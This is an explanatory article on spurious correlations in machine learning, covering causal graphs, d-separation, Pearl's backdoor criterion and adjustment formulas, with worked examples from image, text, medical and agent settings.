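# Spurious correlations and the backdoor criterion: separating causal features from environment-dependent shortcuts

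## Labels, features, environments and causal graphs

Image classifiers, like most predictors built with machine learning, learn from examples. A developer collects inputs, labels each with the right answer, and adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. Anything in the inputs that correlates with the right answer will help the model do this, even if it is irrelevant to the task. In the standard illustration, most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a model can score well by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents this as a thought experiment in which the model then fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach.

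Something similar happens with real systems. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial recognition service photographs of cows in different places. For a photograph taken on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with confidence 0.99. For one cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

One way to work out which features a predictor can rely on in a new environment is to start with a causal graph, a diagram of what affects what. An analyst can then apply a test called the backdoor criterion to the graph to find which variables to hold fixed so that only causal links remain.

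### Environments and ordinary training

The label, Y, is what the model has to predict, here "cow" or "camel". A feature is any property of the input that the model could use, such as the animal's shape or the colour of the ground. An environment, E, is a setting in which someone collects data, such as a country, a hospital or a single camera. Each environment has its own joint distribution of features and label, which is how often each combination of the two occurs. In the thought experiment, the cows stand on green pasture in perhaps 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another.

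Ordinary training takes no account of which environment an example came from. It pools all N examples and picks the predictor f with the lowest average loss,

(1/N) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i),

where the loss ℓ is a penalty for a wrong or unsure answer. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Suppose that camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass, and that each country supplies half of the pictures. The rule "green means cow, beige means camel" is then right on 85% of the pooled data. In a third country, where only 10% of the pictures fit the pattern, it is right 10% of the time, which is a good deal worse than tossing a coin.

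Accuracy in an environment whose distribution differs from the training distribution is out-of-distribution accuracy. Arjovsky and colleagues set a demanding standard for it. They write R_e(f) for the average loss in environment e, and judge a predictor by

R_OOD(f) = max R_e(f),

with the maximum running over every environment that could arise, including hypothetical ones. The pooled figure of 85% gives no warning of how badly the colour rule does by this standard. Common practice hides the problem further, because developers usually shuffle their examples before dividing them into training and test sets. Shuffling makes the two sets alike, and it throws away the record of which pattern held where.

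Beery and colleagues measured how much a classifier's error rate rises at unfamiliar locations, using images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. They trained the classifier on images from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on new images from those locations and on images from nine others. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Both sets of locations were in the same region and had the same species in a similar mix, so differences in the animals present probably do not explain the gap.

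The same experiment suggests that the background accounts for only part of the higher error at new locations. When the researchers cropped each picture to a box around the animal, removing most of the scenery, errors fell to 8.14% at the old locations and 19.56% at the new ones, which is still more than twice as high. Lighting and camera type also differ between locations. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) makes a similar criticism of a later benchmark, CounterAnimals, which sorts animal pictures into easy and hard sets by the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Accuracy can fall on the hard set because a model confuses similar classes, so a drop doesn't necessarily show that the model relies on backgrounds.

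Larger models still have this problem. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in models that answer questions about pictures, which may report an absent object because it usually appears in that kind of scene.

### Reading a causal graph

A causal graph consists of variables and arrows. An arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B, which makes A a parent of B. The descendants of A are the variables you can reach from A by following arrows forwards. A path is any route between two variables along the arrows, whichever way they point. The graph must contain no loops, meaning that no variable can be its own descendant.

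*Graphical Representation of Causal Effects*, a set of course notes, explains that a missing arrow stands for a belief that there is no direct effect, and that the graph does not show the size or sign of any effect. *Causal Diagrams* (2017) adds that any common cause of two variables in the graph must also be in the graph. Leaving out an arrow or a common cause is therefore a strong assumption, which has to come from knowledge of the subject. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, presented the diagrams as a language for combining such knowledge with statistics.

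Longer paths break down into pieces of three variables, which come in three arrangements.

In a chain, A → B → C, A influences C through B. A and C are associated unless we condition on B, which means looking only at cases where B has a given value. In *Causal Inference in Statistics*, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) give the example of a light switch, an electrical circuit and a bulb. The position of the switch helps us predict whether the bulb is on, but once we know that the circuit is closed, it adds no further information.

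A fork, A ← B → C, has a common cause in the middle. Hot weather raises both ice cream sales and violent crime, so the two rise and fall together although neither affects the other. The association disappears among days with the same temperature. Like a chain, a fork is open by default and closed by conditioning on the middle variable.

A collider, A → B ← C, works the other way round. It is closed by default, and conditioning on B, or on any of its descendants, opens it. R-bloggers' *An introduction to Causal inference* uses the example of looks and intelligence, both of which make a person more likely to be in a relationship. In an extreme version, half of all people are handsome, half are intelligent, the two traits are independent, and only those with both are in a relationship. Among single people, none of the handsome ones are intelligent, but half of the others are. Conditioning on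 relationship status has therefore created an association between looks and intelligence that doesn't exist in the whole population.

Together, these rules give d-separation, the graphical test for independence. A set of variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set, or a collider that is not in the set and has no descendant in it. If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given the set. *Conditional Independence and d-Separation* notes that one open path means only that the variables may be dependent.

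An invented medical example has four variables: the hospital (E), whether a patient smokes (X_c), whether the patient has lung disease (Y), and whether a doctor ordered a chest scan (X_s).

E → X_c → Y → X_s ← E

Hospitals (E) serve districts with different smoking rates, and smoking causes lung disease (Y). Lung disease leads doctors to order scans, and some hospitals order scans more readily than others. The hospital affects the disease only through smoking. Two paths connect E and Y. One is the chain E → smoking → Y, and the other is E → scan ← Y, where the scan is a collider.

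| Held fixed | Path through smoking | Path through the scan | Hospital and disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | open | blocked | may be dependent |
| Smoking | blocked | blocked | independent |
| Scan | open | open | may be dependent |
| Smoking and scan | blocked | open | may be dependent |

In the last row, holding more variables fixed makes things worse, because what a scan indicates about illness depends on the hospital. A smoker's scan is no evidence of illness in a hospital that scans everyone on admission, but it is strong evidence in one that scans only patients who are coughing blood.

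Smoking and the scan are the one other pair in the graph without a direct arrow between them. A chain through the disease and a fork at the hospital connect them, so separating them requires conditioning on both the disease and the hospital.

### Observing a value and setting it

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell distinguish conditioning from intervening in *The Effects of Interventions*, a later chapter of their textbook. Conditioning gives P(Y = y | X = x), the probability of y among cases where X happens to equal x. Intervening gives P(Y = y | do(X = x)), the probability of y if someone fixed X at x for the entire population. On a graph, intervening on X deletes every arrow into X and leaves the others in place. If a city closed all its ice cream shops, sales would no longer depend on the temperature, and the crime rate would not change.

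Suppose one switch controls two bulbs that never fail, and the switch is on half the time. If we see that the left bulb is lit, we can be certain that the right one is too. But if an electrician lights the left bulb from a separate battery, the right bulb is lit with probability one half, the same as if nobody had intervened. Past observations would not reveal this without some knowledge of the wiring. The backdoor criterion lets us compute such interventional probabilities, P(Y | do(X = x)), from observational data, but it also requires a causal graph.

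The distinction also improves experiments on models. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studies agents trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools. In training, factual questions came with an added textual cue and usually required a web search, while mathematics questions required a Python interpreter. When the experimenters appended the cue to a mathematics question, the agent called the search tool although the task required Python. Because they changed only the cue and not the question, the change in behaviour is evidence about the cue specifically, unlike a drop in accuracy at a new camera. The experiment shows that the cue affects the model's output, even though it has no effect on which tool is correct.

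### Cause, stability and usefulness

A feature can have any one of three properties without the other two: it causes the label, it has the same relation to the label in every environment, or it helps predict the label. Discussions of spurious correlation often conflate these properties.

In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the causal feature X_c is random noise with variance σ². The label Y is X_c plus independent noise of the same variance, and the spurious feature X_s is Y plus independent noise of variance 1. The variance σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. A least-squares regression of Y on X_c alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. A regression on X_s alone gives σ²/(σ² + ½), which is 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second. With both features in the regression, the weight on X_s is σ²/(σ² + 1), which also varies between environments.

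The cause X_c is stable in the sense that the expected label for a given X_c never changes, although the scatter around it does. But X_c is a much worse predictor than X_s. Using X_c alone leaves an average squared error of σ², which is 10 or 20, while using both features brings the error below 1. ERM on an equal mixture of the two environments therefore puts a weight of 15/16 on X_s. If an intervention then sets X_s to one million, the label is still typically a single-digit number, but the trained predictor returns something near 937,500, while the rule "predict X_c" does no worse than before.

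A feature can cause the label and still have no predictive value. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give the example of a staircase light with a switch at each end, which is on exactly when the two switches agree. If one switch is equally likely to be up or down, the position of the other has no predictive value, though flipping it always changes the light. Stability does not guarantee a useful predictor either. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a predictor with no features, which always returns the same guess, is perfectly stable and nearly worthless.

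In the two-bulb example, the left bulb is a stable and useful predictor of the right one but not a cause of it, and this combination causes the most confusion. If every house has the same wiring and the bulbs never fail, the left bulb predicts the right one perfectly in every house, however often the residents use the switch.

How far this stability extends depends on the environments considered. If each bulb has an independent 10% chance of a fault that reverses its state, a lit left bulb means an 82% chance that the right one is lit in a house where the switch is up half the time. In a house where the switch is up a tenth of the time, the chance is 50%. In a house where somebody has unscrewed the left bulb, its state doesn't help predict whether the right one is lit.

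Authors define "spurious" differently, and the bulbs show how. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past, which excludes the faultless bulbs. *Probing the Probes* (2025) includes them, because it counts a feature as spurious if it is predictive but not causally necessary. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, calls any attribute spurious if its presence changes the probability of the label in the training data. This definition is convenient for searching data, but taken literally it would make smoking a spurious predictor of lung disease. The pasture and the chest scan better fit a narrower definition, in which a spurious feature predicts the label without causing it, through an association that can change with the environment.

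Even then, a model may not use a spurious feature that is present in the data. *UNMASK* points out that a trained classifier may exploit only some of the attributes available to it. The ones it relies on are shortcuts.

Whether the cow's shape is a causal feature depends on what the label is. If Y is the word an annotator writes down for the photograph, then the shape in the picture is among its causes and the grass ideally is not. If Y is the animal's species, the arrow runs from the species to the shape. Arjovsky and colleagues present this disagreement as a dialogue between two students, one of whom gives an example where the annotator's view does not apply, in which the input is an X-ray image and the label is the result of a tumour biopsy.

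## How a feature's link to the label comes to vary between environments

Each variable in a causal graph has a rule that produces it from its parents and some random noise. Arjovsky and colleagues treat a new environment as a change to one or more of these rules. The change can affect how a feature arises, but it must not change the expected label for given values of the label's parents. Otherwise, nothing a model learned in one environment would carry over to another. An arrow from E to a variable means that the variable's rule differs between environments.

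A feature that does not cause the label can become associated with it in three ways. The label can affect the feature, a hidden variable can affect both, or the feature and the label can both influence which examples enter the data.

### The label generates the feature

Arjovsky and colleagues built a dataset of this kind from images of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. They coloured images red if their final label was 1 and green if it was 0, but swapped the colour for 10% of images in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

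Let X_c be the preliminary label, which the shape of the digit reveals, Y the final label and X_s the colour, with 1 for red. The graph is

X_c → Y → X_s ← E

If both labels are equally common, Bayes' rule gives, for the environment with 10% mismatches,

P(Y = 1 | X_s = 1) = P(X_s = 1 | Y = 1) P(Y = 1) / P(X_s = 1) = (0.9 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.9.

| | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
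| Colour mismatches | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| P(Y = 1 given X_s = 1) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| P(Y = 1 given X_c = 1) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy of following the colour | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Accuracy of following the digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |

On an equal mixture of the two training environments, predicting the label from the colour is right 85% of the time, the same accuracy as the rule about green and beige landscapes. Using the digit as well would not improve this accuracy. Suppose an image is red but shows a low digit. The colour multiplies the odds of label 1 by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and the digit divides them by 3. Label 1 is still the better guess, with a probability of about 65%, so a model that minimises training errors should predict the label from the colour whenever the two disagree.

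A neural network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained in the ordinary way behaved much like this, with 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test. Training accuracy was above 85% probably because the network memorised some of the random flips. Test accuracy was above 10%, which suggests that the digit still had some influence. When they trained on grey versions of the images, accuracy was 73.5% in training and 73.0% at test.

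The colour is a collider between E and Y, like the chest scan in the hospital example, so the label depends on the environment only among images of the same colour.

The colour's link to the label can also change while the colouring rule stays the same. Suppose a new environment has mostly high digits, with X_c = 1 in 90% of images, and the colour still mismatches the label 10% of the time. Label 1 now makes up 70% of the images, and P(Y = 1 | X_s = 1) rises from 0.9 to about 0.95. P(Y = 1 | X_c = 1) is still 0.75.

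These numbers are compatible with either direction of the arrow between the digit and the label. Shalit (2022), in *On calibration and out-of-domain generalization*, presents a simplified version in which a coin toss decides the label and both features are noisy copies of the label. With the same flip rates and balanced labels, this version produces the same records as X_c → Y, even though neither feature causes the label.

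Shalit's main example is a set of hospitals, each with its own imaging equipment. Some pixels of an X-ray depend only on the disease, while others also depend on the hospital's set-up. Patient demographics affect who gets the disease. Among patients with the same demographics, the pixels that depend only on the disease have the same link to it in every hospital, so an effect of the label can be a reliable sign of it. The pixels that also depend on the set-up are less reliable. Shalit describes COVID-19 detectors whose performance dropped sharply between hospitals and which often relied on clinically irrelevant details, such as left and right markers.

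### A hidden common cause

Brand reputation can link two unrelated remarks in a beer review. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, consider reviews that comment on a beer's taste (X_T) and its appearance (X_A). Annotators read the comments on appearance and record whether they are favourable (Y). Good brands (U) tend to make beers that both taste and look good, so the graph is

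X_T ← U → X_A → Y

Liu and colleagues let each variable be 0 or 1, make good and bad brands equally common, and give each arrow a 90% chance of passing on the same value. If a review praises the taste, the calculation goes along the path one step at a time:

P(U = 1 | X_T = 1) = 0.9

P(X_A = 1 | X_T = 1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

P(Y = 1 | X_T = 1) = 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756

Observing praise for the taste therefore raises the probability of a favourable label from 0.5 to 0.756, although the praise has no effect on the label. If an editor inserted such praise into every review, the probability would stay at 0.5.

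Suppose that in another country the good brands usually taste bad, so X_T matches U only 10% of the time. The three lines become 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244, and praise for the taste now predicts an unfavourable label. Comments on appearance predict the label equally well in both countries, with P(Y = 1 | X_A = 1) = 0.9.

The environment can also change how common each value of the hidden cause is. If 90% of beers come from good brands and all the links are at 0.9 again, praise for the taste gives a probability of 0.812 and criticism gives 0.5, up from 0.244 in the original market. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from online shopping, where a model predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will get. Book reviewers may be more upbeat than clothing reviewers, and book reviews may also get more votes. Cheerful language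 then predicts more votes, and how strongly it does so depends on the share of products that are books.

In the beer example, unlike the coloured digits, a review's comments on taste add no information about the label once we know what it says about appearance, because X_A blocks the only path. A model that reads the appearance comments correctly therefore gains nothing from the taste comments. The problem Liu and colleagues study arises in systems that first select a short passage and then predict from that passage alone, because they may select the comments on taste instead of those on appearance.

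A hidden cause that affects the label directly is harder to deal with:

X_c → Y ← U → X_s ← E

Here X_s helps predict the label even when a model uses X_c perfectly, because X_s carries information about U that X_c lacks. If the environment changes only how X_s depends on U, the link between X_c and the label stays the same. But that link can change too if the environment changes how common each value of U is.

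### Selection into the data

A feature can predict the label in a dataset even if the two are unrelated in the world. Veitch and colleagues imagine a collection of film reviews that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies get that many, but only excellent horror films do. Within the collection, genre then predicts quality. If S = 1 means that an example is in the data, the graph is

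Y → S ← X_s

with a further arrow from E to S if the rule for inclusion differs between environments. S is a collider, and anyone who works with the collection has already conditioned on it.

Selection can reproduce the coloured digits exactly. In the starting population, a coin toss decides each image's colour, regardless of its digit or label. A curator keeps every image whose colour matches its label and one in nine of the rest. Among the remaining red images, nine have label 1 for every one with label 0, so P(Y = 1 | X_s = 1) is 0.9. Keeping every match and one mismatch in four gives 0.8, and keeping every mismatch and one match in nine gives 0.1.

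The joint distribution of digit, label and colour is the same as when the label generated the colour, so an analyst cannot tell from these records which process produced them and has to know how the data came about. The process matters if the model is later used on images that no curator has filtered, because colour will still predict the label if the label generates it, but will be useless if the curator's selection created the association.

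The curator's rule keeps both labels equally often, which leaves the digit's link to the label at 0.75. A rule that keeps one label more often can change how well even a genuine cause predicts the label. Suppose that half of all films are horror films and the rest are romantic comedies. In each genre, half the films have a good script, which is a genuine cause of quality: 75% of those films are excellent, compared with 25% of the others. If a collection includes every romantic comedy but only the excellent horror films, about 86% of its films with a good script are excellent, up from 75% before selection. Veitch and colleagues avoid one source of such changes by considering only shifts that leave the overall frequency of the label unchanged.

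Researchers often use a sampling rule to create environments. One set of simulations in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) uses a single parameter to control the strength and direction of the spurious correlation. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) builds all three mechanisms into text datasets to test a training method, changing one number between environments each time.

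| Mechanism | Graph | What the environment sets | Two training environments | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label generates feature | Y → X_s ← E | Chance that an inserted word matches the label | 0.70 and 0.90 | 0 |
| Hidden cause | Y ← U → X_s ← E | Chance that the feature has the opposite value to U | 0.01 and 0.10 | 1 |
| Selection | Y → S ← X_s, with E → S | Share of the retained texts in which feature and label match | 0.70 and 0.90 | 0 |

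In the hidden-cause version, Grunenwald and colleagues keep the effect of U on the label fixed. All three test environments completely reverse the feature's link to the label. This makes reliance on the feature easy to detect, but it is a more extreme change than most models will encounter in use.

### Shortcuts in X-rays, questions and agents

Doctors treat many collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. The disease leads to the drain, so a drain in an X-ray is a sign of pneumothorax. But it is a poor sign to rely on, because automatic diagnosis is most useful for untreated patients, who don't have a drain yet.

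*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, in which a network had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

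Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, when they tested MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and reports. Incorrect drain labels may be part of the reason. For patients without pneumothorax, these labels came from another model, and three of the five images the researchers inspected showed a drain despite being labeled "no drain". The comparison can also fail to reveal the shortcut, because drains can't help a model rank images that all show a drain or all lack one. A model that detected only drains would score 0.5 both on images with drains and on images without.

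Pneumothorax is linked to drains because drains are used to treat it, and *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) sets the strength of that link by selecting cases. In its training data, 75% of the pneumothorax cases show a drain and 75% of the other cases do not. In its test data, all four combinations of drain and pneumothorax status are equally common. The rule "a drain means pneumothorax" is therefore right 75% of the time in training and 50% at test.

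Language models can learn a similar shortcut from grammar. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 statements about people, places, organisations and creative works. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a film's genre, had its own sequence of parts of speech, so the type of fact was a common cause of the grammar and the answer. They then broke the link between grammar and answer by putting the same names into a sentence pattern from another subject area.

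The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, scored 0.94 with the familiar sentence pattern and 0.40 with the unfamiliar one. Replacing key words with their opposites while keeping the familiar grammar lowered the score only to 0.93. Even if the model answered from memorised pairs of names, that would not explain why the score dropped when only the sentence pattern changed.

In the most striking example from Shaib and colleagues, a model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The models they fine-tuned did not typically do this, scoring only 0.13 to 0.24 on such scrambled sentences even with the familiar pattern. Results were mixed for models they did not fine-tune. On a sentiment test with synonyms substituted, changing the pattern cut the score of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model from 0.85 to 0.48, but Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 either way.

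A common cause can also mislead agents that store and retrieve past experience. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives an example from a simulated household. A task that involves heating food leads the agent to retrieve memories that mention a microwave, and it also makes "go to microwave" the right action. The agent may then go to the microwave whenever a memory mentions one. Adding a memory system called A-Mem to the model Qwen3.6-27B raised its accuracy on ordinary household tasks from 51.9% to 76.3%. It also raised the rate of spurious reasoning from 10.6% to 39.5% on queries with an observable common cause. The researchers built those queries to trigger the error, so the rates do not show how often it happens in normal use.

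### Non-causal and non-robust

"Spurious" can mean that a feature does not cause the label, or that its link to the label will not hold in other environments. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, separates these meanings with the sentence "the pizza was amazing". Suppose that reviewers mostly like pizza and dislike sushi, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. "Pizza" is spurious in both senses, because replacing it with "movie" does not change the sentiment, and it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza. "Amazing" is not spurious in either sense, because replacing it with "greasy" reverses the sentiment, and it is hard to imagine reviewers who would use "amazing" as a criticism.

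In Eisenstein's model, a review that mentions pizza is positive with probability (1 + α)/2, where α measures how far reviewers prefer pizza to sushi. The probability is 0.9 when α = 0.8 and 0.1 when α = −0.8. These are the same values as for the colour in the first training environment and the test environment. The meanings of the words don't change with α.

Eisenstein reconciles the two senses by arguing that non-causal features are unlikely to be robust. The argument rests on sparse mechanism shift, the idea that a complex system consists of fairly independent parts and that only a few of them change in a new environment. In the beer example, the link from taste to the label depends on how common good brands are and on all three arrows, so a change in any of these can alter it. The link from appearance to the label depends on only one arrow, so it is less likely to change. If only the arrow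 from brand to appearance changed, so that good brands usually looked bad, taste would mislead the model, but appearance would predict the label as well as before.

This argument is about what is likely, and it has exceptions, such as the two bulbs on one switch. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives an example from nature, where the peak brightness of the night could predict the tides fairly well because both depend on the moon's position.

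### A word that matters without settling the label

A feature can also cause the label and still have an unreliable link to it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compare the words "Titanic" and "not", which can both correlate with a label. "Titanic" may go with positive reviews because search engines return favourable reviews of famous films, but removing the word doesn't change what the reviewer thought. The word "not" often changes the label, but we can't tell which label is right without reading the other words.

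Joshi and colleagues express the difference with two probabilities, which they average over the rest of the text. For a feature value x and a label y,

- the probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if x were replaced, among examples that have both x and y;
- the probability of sufficiency is the chance that inserting x would produce y, among examples that have neither.

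The probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency are both close to zero for "Titanic", though there are exceptions such as a review that calls a film as good as *Titanic*. For "not", the probability of necessity is high and the probability of sufficiency is low. One example comes from a task where the model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence describes an amount that compounds over time, and the second uses "not" to deny that it will grow. Without the "not", the second sentence would not contradict the first.

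Joshi and colleagues call any feature spurious if its probability of sufficiency is below 1. They admit this is strict, since context can change the effect of almost any word. Under the narrower definition, a spurious feature must not cause the label, so "Titanic" is spurious but "not" isn't.

A model that relies on "not" alone can still fail in a new environment, just as one that relies on "Titanic" can. Suppose that positive and negative reviews are equally common, and that "not" appears in 10% of the positive ones and 40% of the negative ones. A review containing "not" is then negative with probability 0.8. On a website where reviewers prefer phrases like "not bad at all", the two rates might be reversed, and the probability would be 0.2, even though the rule that turns whole sentences into sentiments is the same on both sites. In Eisenstein's model, if half of the positive reviews and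 half of the negative ones use a negation, the negation and the adjective behave like the two switches of the staircase light, and neither predicts the sentiment on its own.

The difference also affects how to test a model. For "Titanic", a tester can swap in another film and check that the prediction stays the same. Replacing "not" should often change the prediction, so the tester has to keep the word and vary the rest of the sentence, which brings in other features. Joshi and colleagues show how much these other features can matter when testing another feature that is necessary but not sufficient, the number of words that two sentences share. They tested the model RoBERTa-large on pairs that shared many words but where the second sentence did not follow from the first. Its accuracy was 93.6% on pairs from the dataset it was trained on, but 56.2% on a purpose-built set. That set included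 constructions that are rare in the training data, such as the passive voice, so the lower score can't be attributed to reliance on shared words alone.

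## The backdoor criterion and what adjustment computes

In the beer reviews, the probability of a favourable label is 0.756 if we observe praise for the taste, but 0.5 if an editor inserts that praise. We could calculate both numbers because we knew how often each arrow passes on its value. An analyst usually has only records and some idea of which arrows exist. The analyst can use the backdoor criterion to check whether the records contain the variables needed to calculate the second probability, and the adjustment formula to calculate it.

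### Pearl's two conditions

Pearl stated the criterion for an ordered pair of variables, a cause X and an outcome Y, in a given causal graph. A set of variables Z satisfies it if

1. Z contains no descendant of X, and
2. Z blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow pointing into X.

The paths in condition 2 are the backdoor paths, and the simplest is a fork, X ← Z → Y. An open backdoor path can associate X with Y even if X has no influence on Y, so an analyst estimating X's effect has to close it. In the hospital example, the only backdoor path from smoking to lung disease runs through the hospital and the scan, and it is already closed because the scan is a collider. The empty set therefore satisfies the criterion, and the analyst can compare smokers with non-smokers directly.

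Condition 1 looks less natural, and a reader of Pearl's blog complained that it seemed contrived. Pearl replied in *Back-door criterion and epidemiology* (2007) that the analyst wants to block every spurious path, leave the causal paths alone and create no new spurious paths. Conditioning on a descendant of X can disturb causal paths or create new spurious ones.

Suppose a drug helps patients by lowering their blood pressure. Comparing only patients with equal blood pressure would hide the benefit. Comparing patients with equally bad headaches, which high blood pressure causes, would hide part of it and add a subtler error. Salt also raises blood pressure, so blood pressure is a collider between the drug and salt. Among patients with equally bad headaches, those on the drug will tend to eat more salt, which makes the drug look worse than it is.

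Pearl also concedes in his reply that some descendants of X are harmless: those that are not downstream of any mediator or of the outcome. If the drug turns urine orange, adjusting for the colour introduces no bias, though it may make the estimate less precise. The 1995 criterion is therefore stricter than it needs to be. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) sets out a later version, the adjustment criterion, which allows harmless descendants. Even so, whenever a valid set exists, at least one also passes the original test, because a valid set with no superfluous members always satisfies Pearl's two conditions, as *Adjustment Criteria in Causal Diagrams* (2012) proves.

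Z doesn't have to include the common cause. In an example from *The Effects of Interventions*, socioeconomic status affects both a patient's weight and whether the patient takes a drug, and weight affects recovery. Socioeconomic status is unmeasured, but weight lies on the backdoor path, drug ← status → weight → recovery, so adjusting for weight is enough.

A variable can also close one backdoor path and open another. Suppose that a graph contains these two:

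X ← W → Y

X ← A → W ← B → Y

Holding W fixed blocks the first path, because W is the middle of a fork there, but opens the second, because W is a collider there. The analyst therefore also has to hold A or B fixed to close the second path. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) works through a larger graph of this kind, in which holding any one of four further variables fixed closes the second path.

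### Deriving the formula

After an intervention that sets X to x, we can split the population by the value of Z and apply the law of total probability:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x))

We can't estimate either factor on the right directly from the records, because nobody has carried out the intervention. Each of Pearl's conditions lets us replace one of these factors with one that we can.

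By condition 1, X affects nothing in Z, so setting X leaves the distribution of Z as it was, and P(z | do(x)) = P(z). By condition 2, once we hold Z fixed, only X's own effect connects X with Y. It then makes no difference whether X arrived at x by itself or somebody put it there, so P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | x, z). Substituting both gives the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

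To adjust for Z, an analyst finds how often the outcome occurs among cases with X = x at each level of Z, then averages these rates, weighting each by its level's share of the whole population.

Multiplying and dividing each term by P(x | z) gives an equivalent form:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(x, y, z) / P(x | z)

In inverse-probability weighting, the analyst takes the cases with X = x and weights each by 1/P(x | z), so a case counts for more if its value of X is rare at its level of Z. Statisticians call P(x | z) the propensity score.

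### A worked example

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients, half with a mild form of an illness (Z = 1) and half with a severe form (Z = 0). Doctors give a drug (X = 1) to 90% of the mild cases and 10% of the severe ones. The probability of recovery (Y = 1) is 0.1 + 0.2X + 0.6Z, so the drug adds 0.2 and having the mild form adds 0.6. The only backdoor path is X ← Z → Y, and conditioning on Z blocks it.

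| Illness | Drug | Patients | Recoveries | Recovery rate | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | yes | 450 | 405 | 0.9 | 1/0.9 | 500 | 450 |
| Severe | yes | 50 | 15 | 0.3 | 1/0.1 | 500 | 150 |
| Mild | no | 50 | 35 | 0.7 | 1/0.1 | 500 | 350 |
| Severe | no | 450 | 45 | 0.1 | 1/0.9 | 500 | 50 |

Of the 500 patients who took the drug, 420 recovered, a rate of 0.84. Of the 500 who did not, 80 recovered, a rate of 0.16. The difference of 0.68 is more than three times the drug's real effect, because most of the patients who took the drug were only mildly ill. Adjustment gives

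P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.40

and the difference is now 0.20, as it should be. Weighting leads to the same place. In the weighted columns, 600 of 1,000 patients recover with the drug and 400 of 1,000 without it. Mild and severe cases are now equally common in both groups, as they would be if doctors had tossed a coin to decide who got the drug.

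The raw and adjusted calculations use the same recovery rates at each level of severity and differ only in how they average them. If we use P(z | x), the mix of mild and severe cases among patients who took the drug, we get

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.84

which is the raw figure again. The law of total probability guarantees this for any dataset. Splitting the patients by severity therefore corrects nothing by itself, and the whole correction lies in replacing P(z | x) with P(z). It is an easy mistake to make, since anyone who computes the rates within each group and then averages over the patients who actually took the drug has undone the adjustment.

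If the drug is replaced with a sugar pill and the probability of recovery is 0.2 + 0.6Z, the pill is a purely spurious feature, but it still predicts recovery well. The raw recovery rates are 0.74 for patients who took it and 0.26 for those who did not. Within each level of severity, the pill makes no difference, and the rate is 0.8 for mild cases and 0.2 for severe ones. The adjusted rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50 with or without the pill.

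The raw figures also depend on how the hospital assigns the drug. Suppose a second hospital has the same mix of patients but gives the drug to 10% of its mild cases and 90% of its severe ones. The raw recovery rate is 0.36 with the drug and 0.64 without it, so the drug looks harmful. The adjusted figures are still 0.60 and 0.40. But they do depend on the mix of patients, because the formula contains P(z). In a hospital where 90% of patients have the mild form, the adjusted rates are 0.84 and 0.64. The difference between them stays at 0.20 only because this drug helps mild and severe cases equally.

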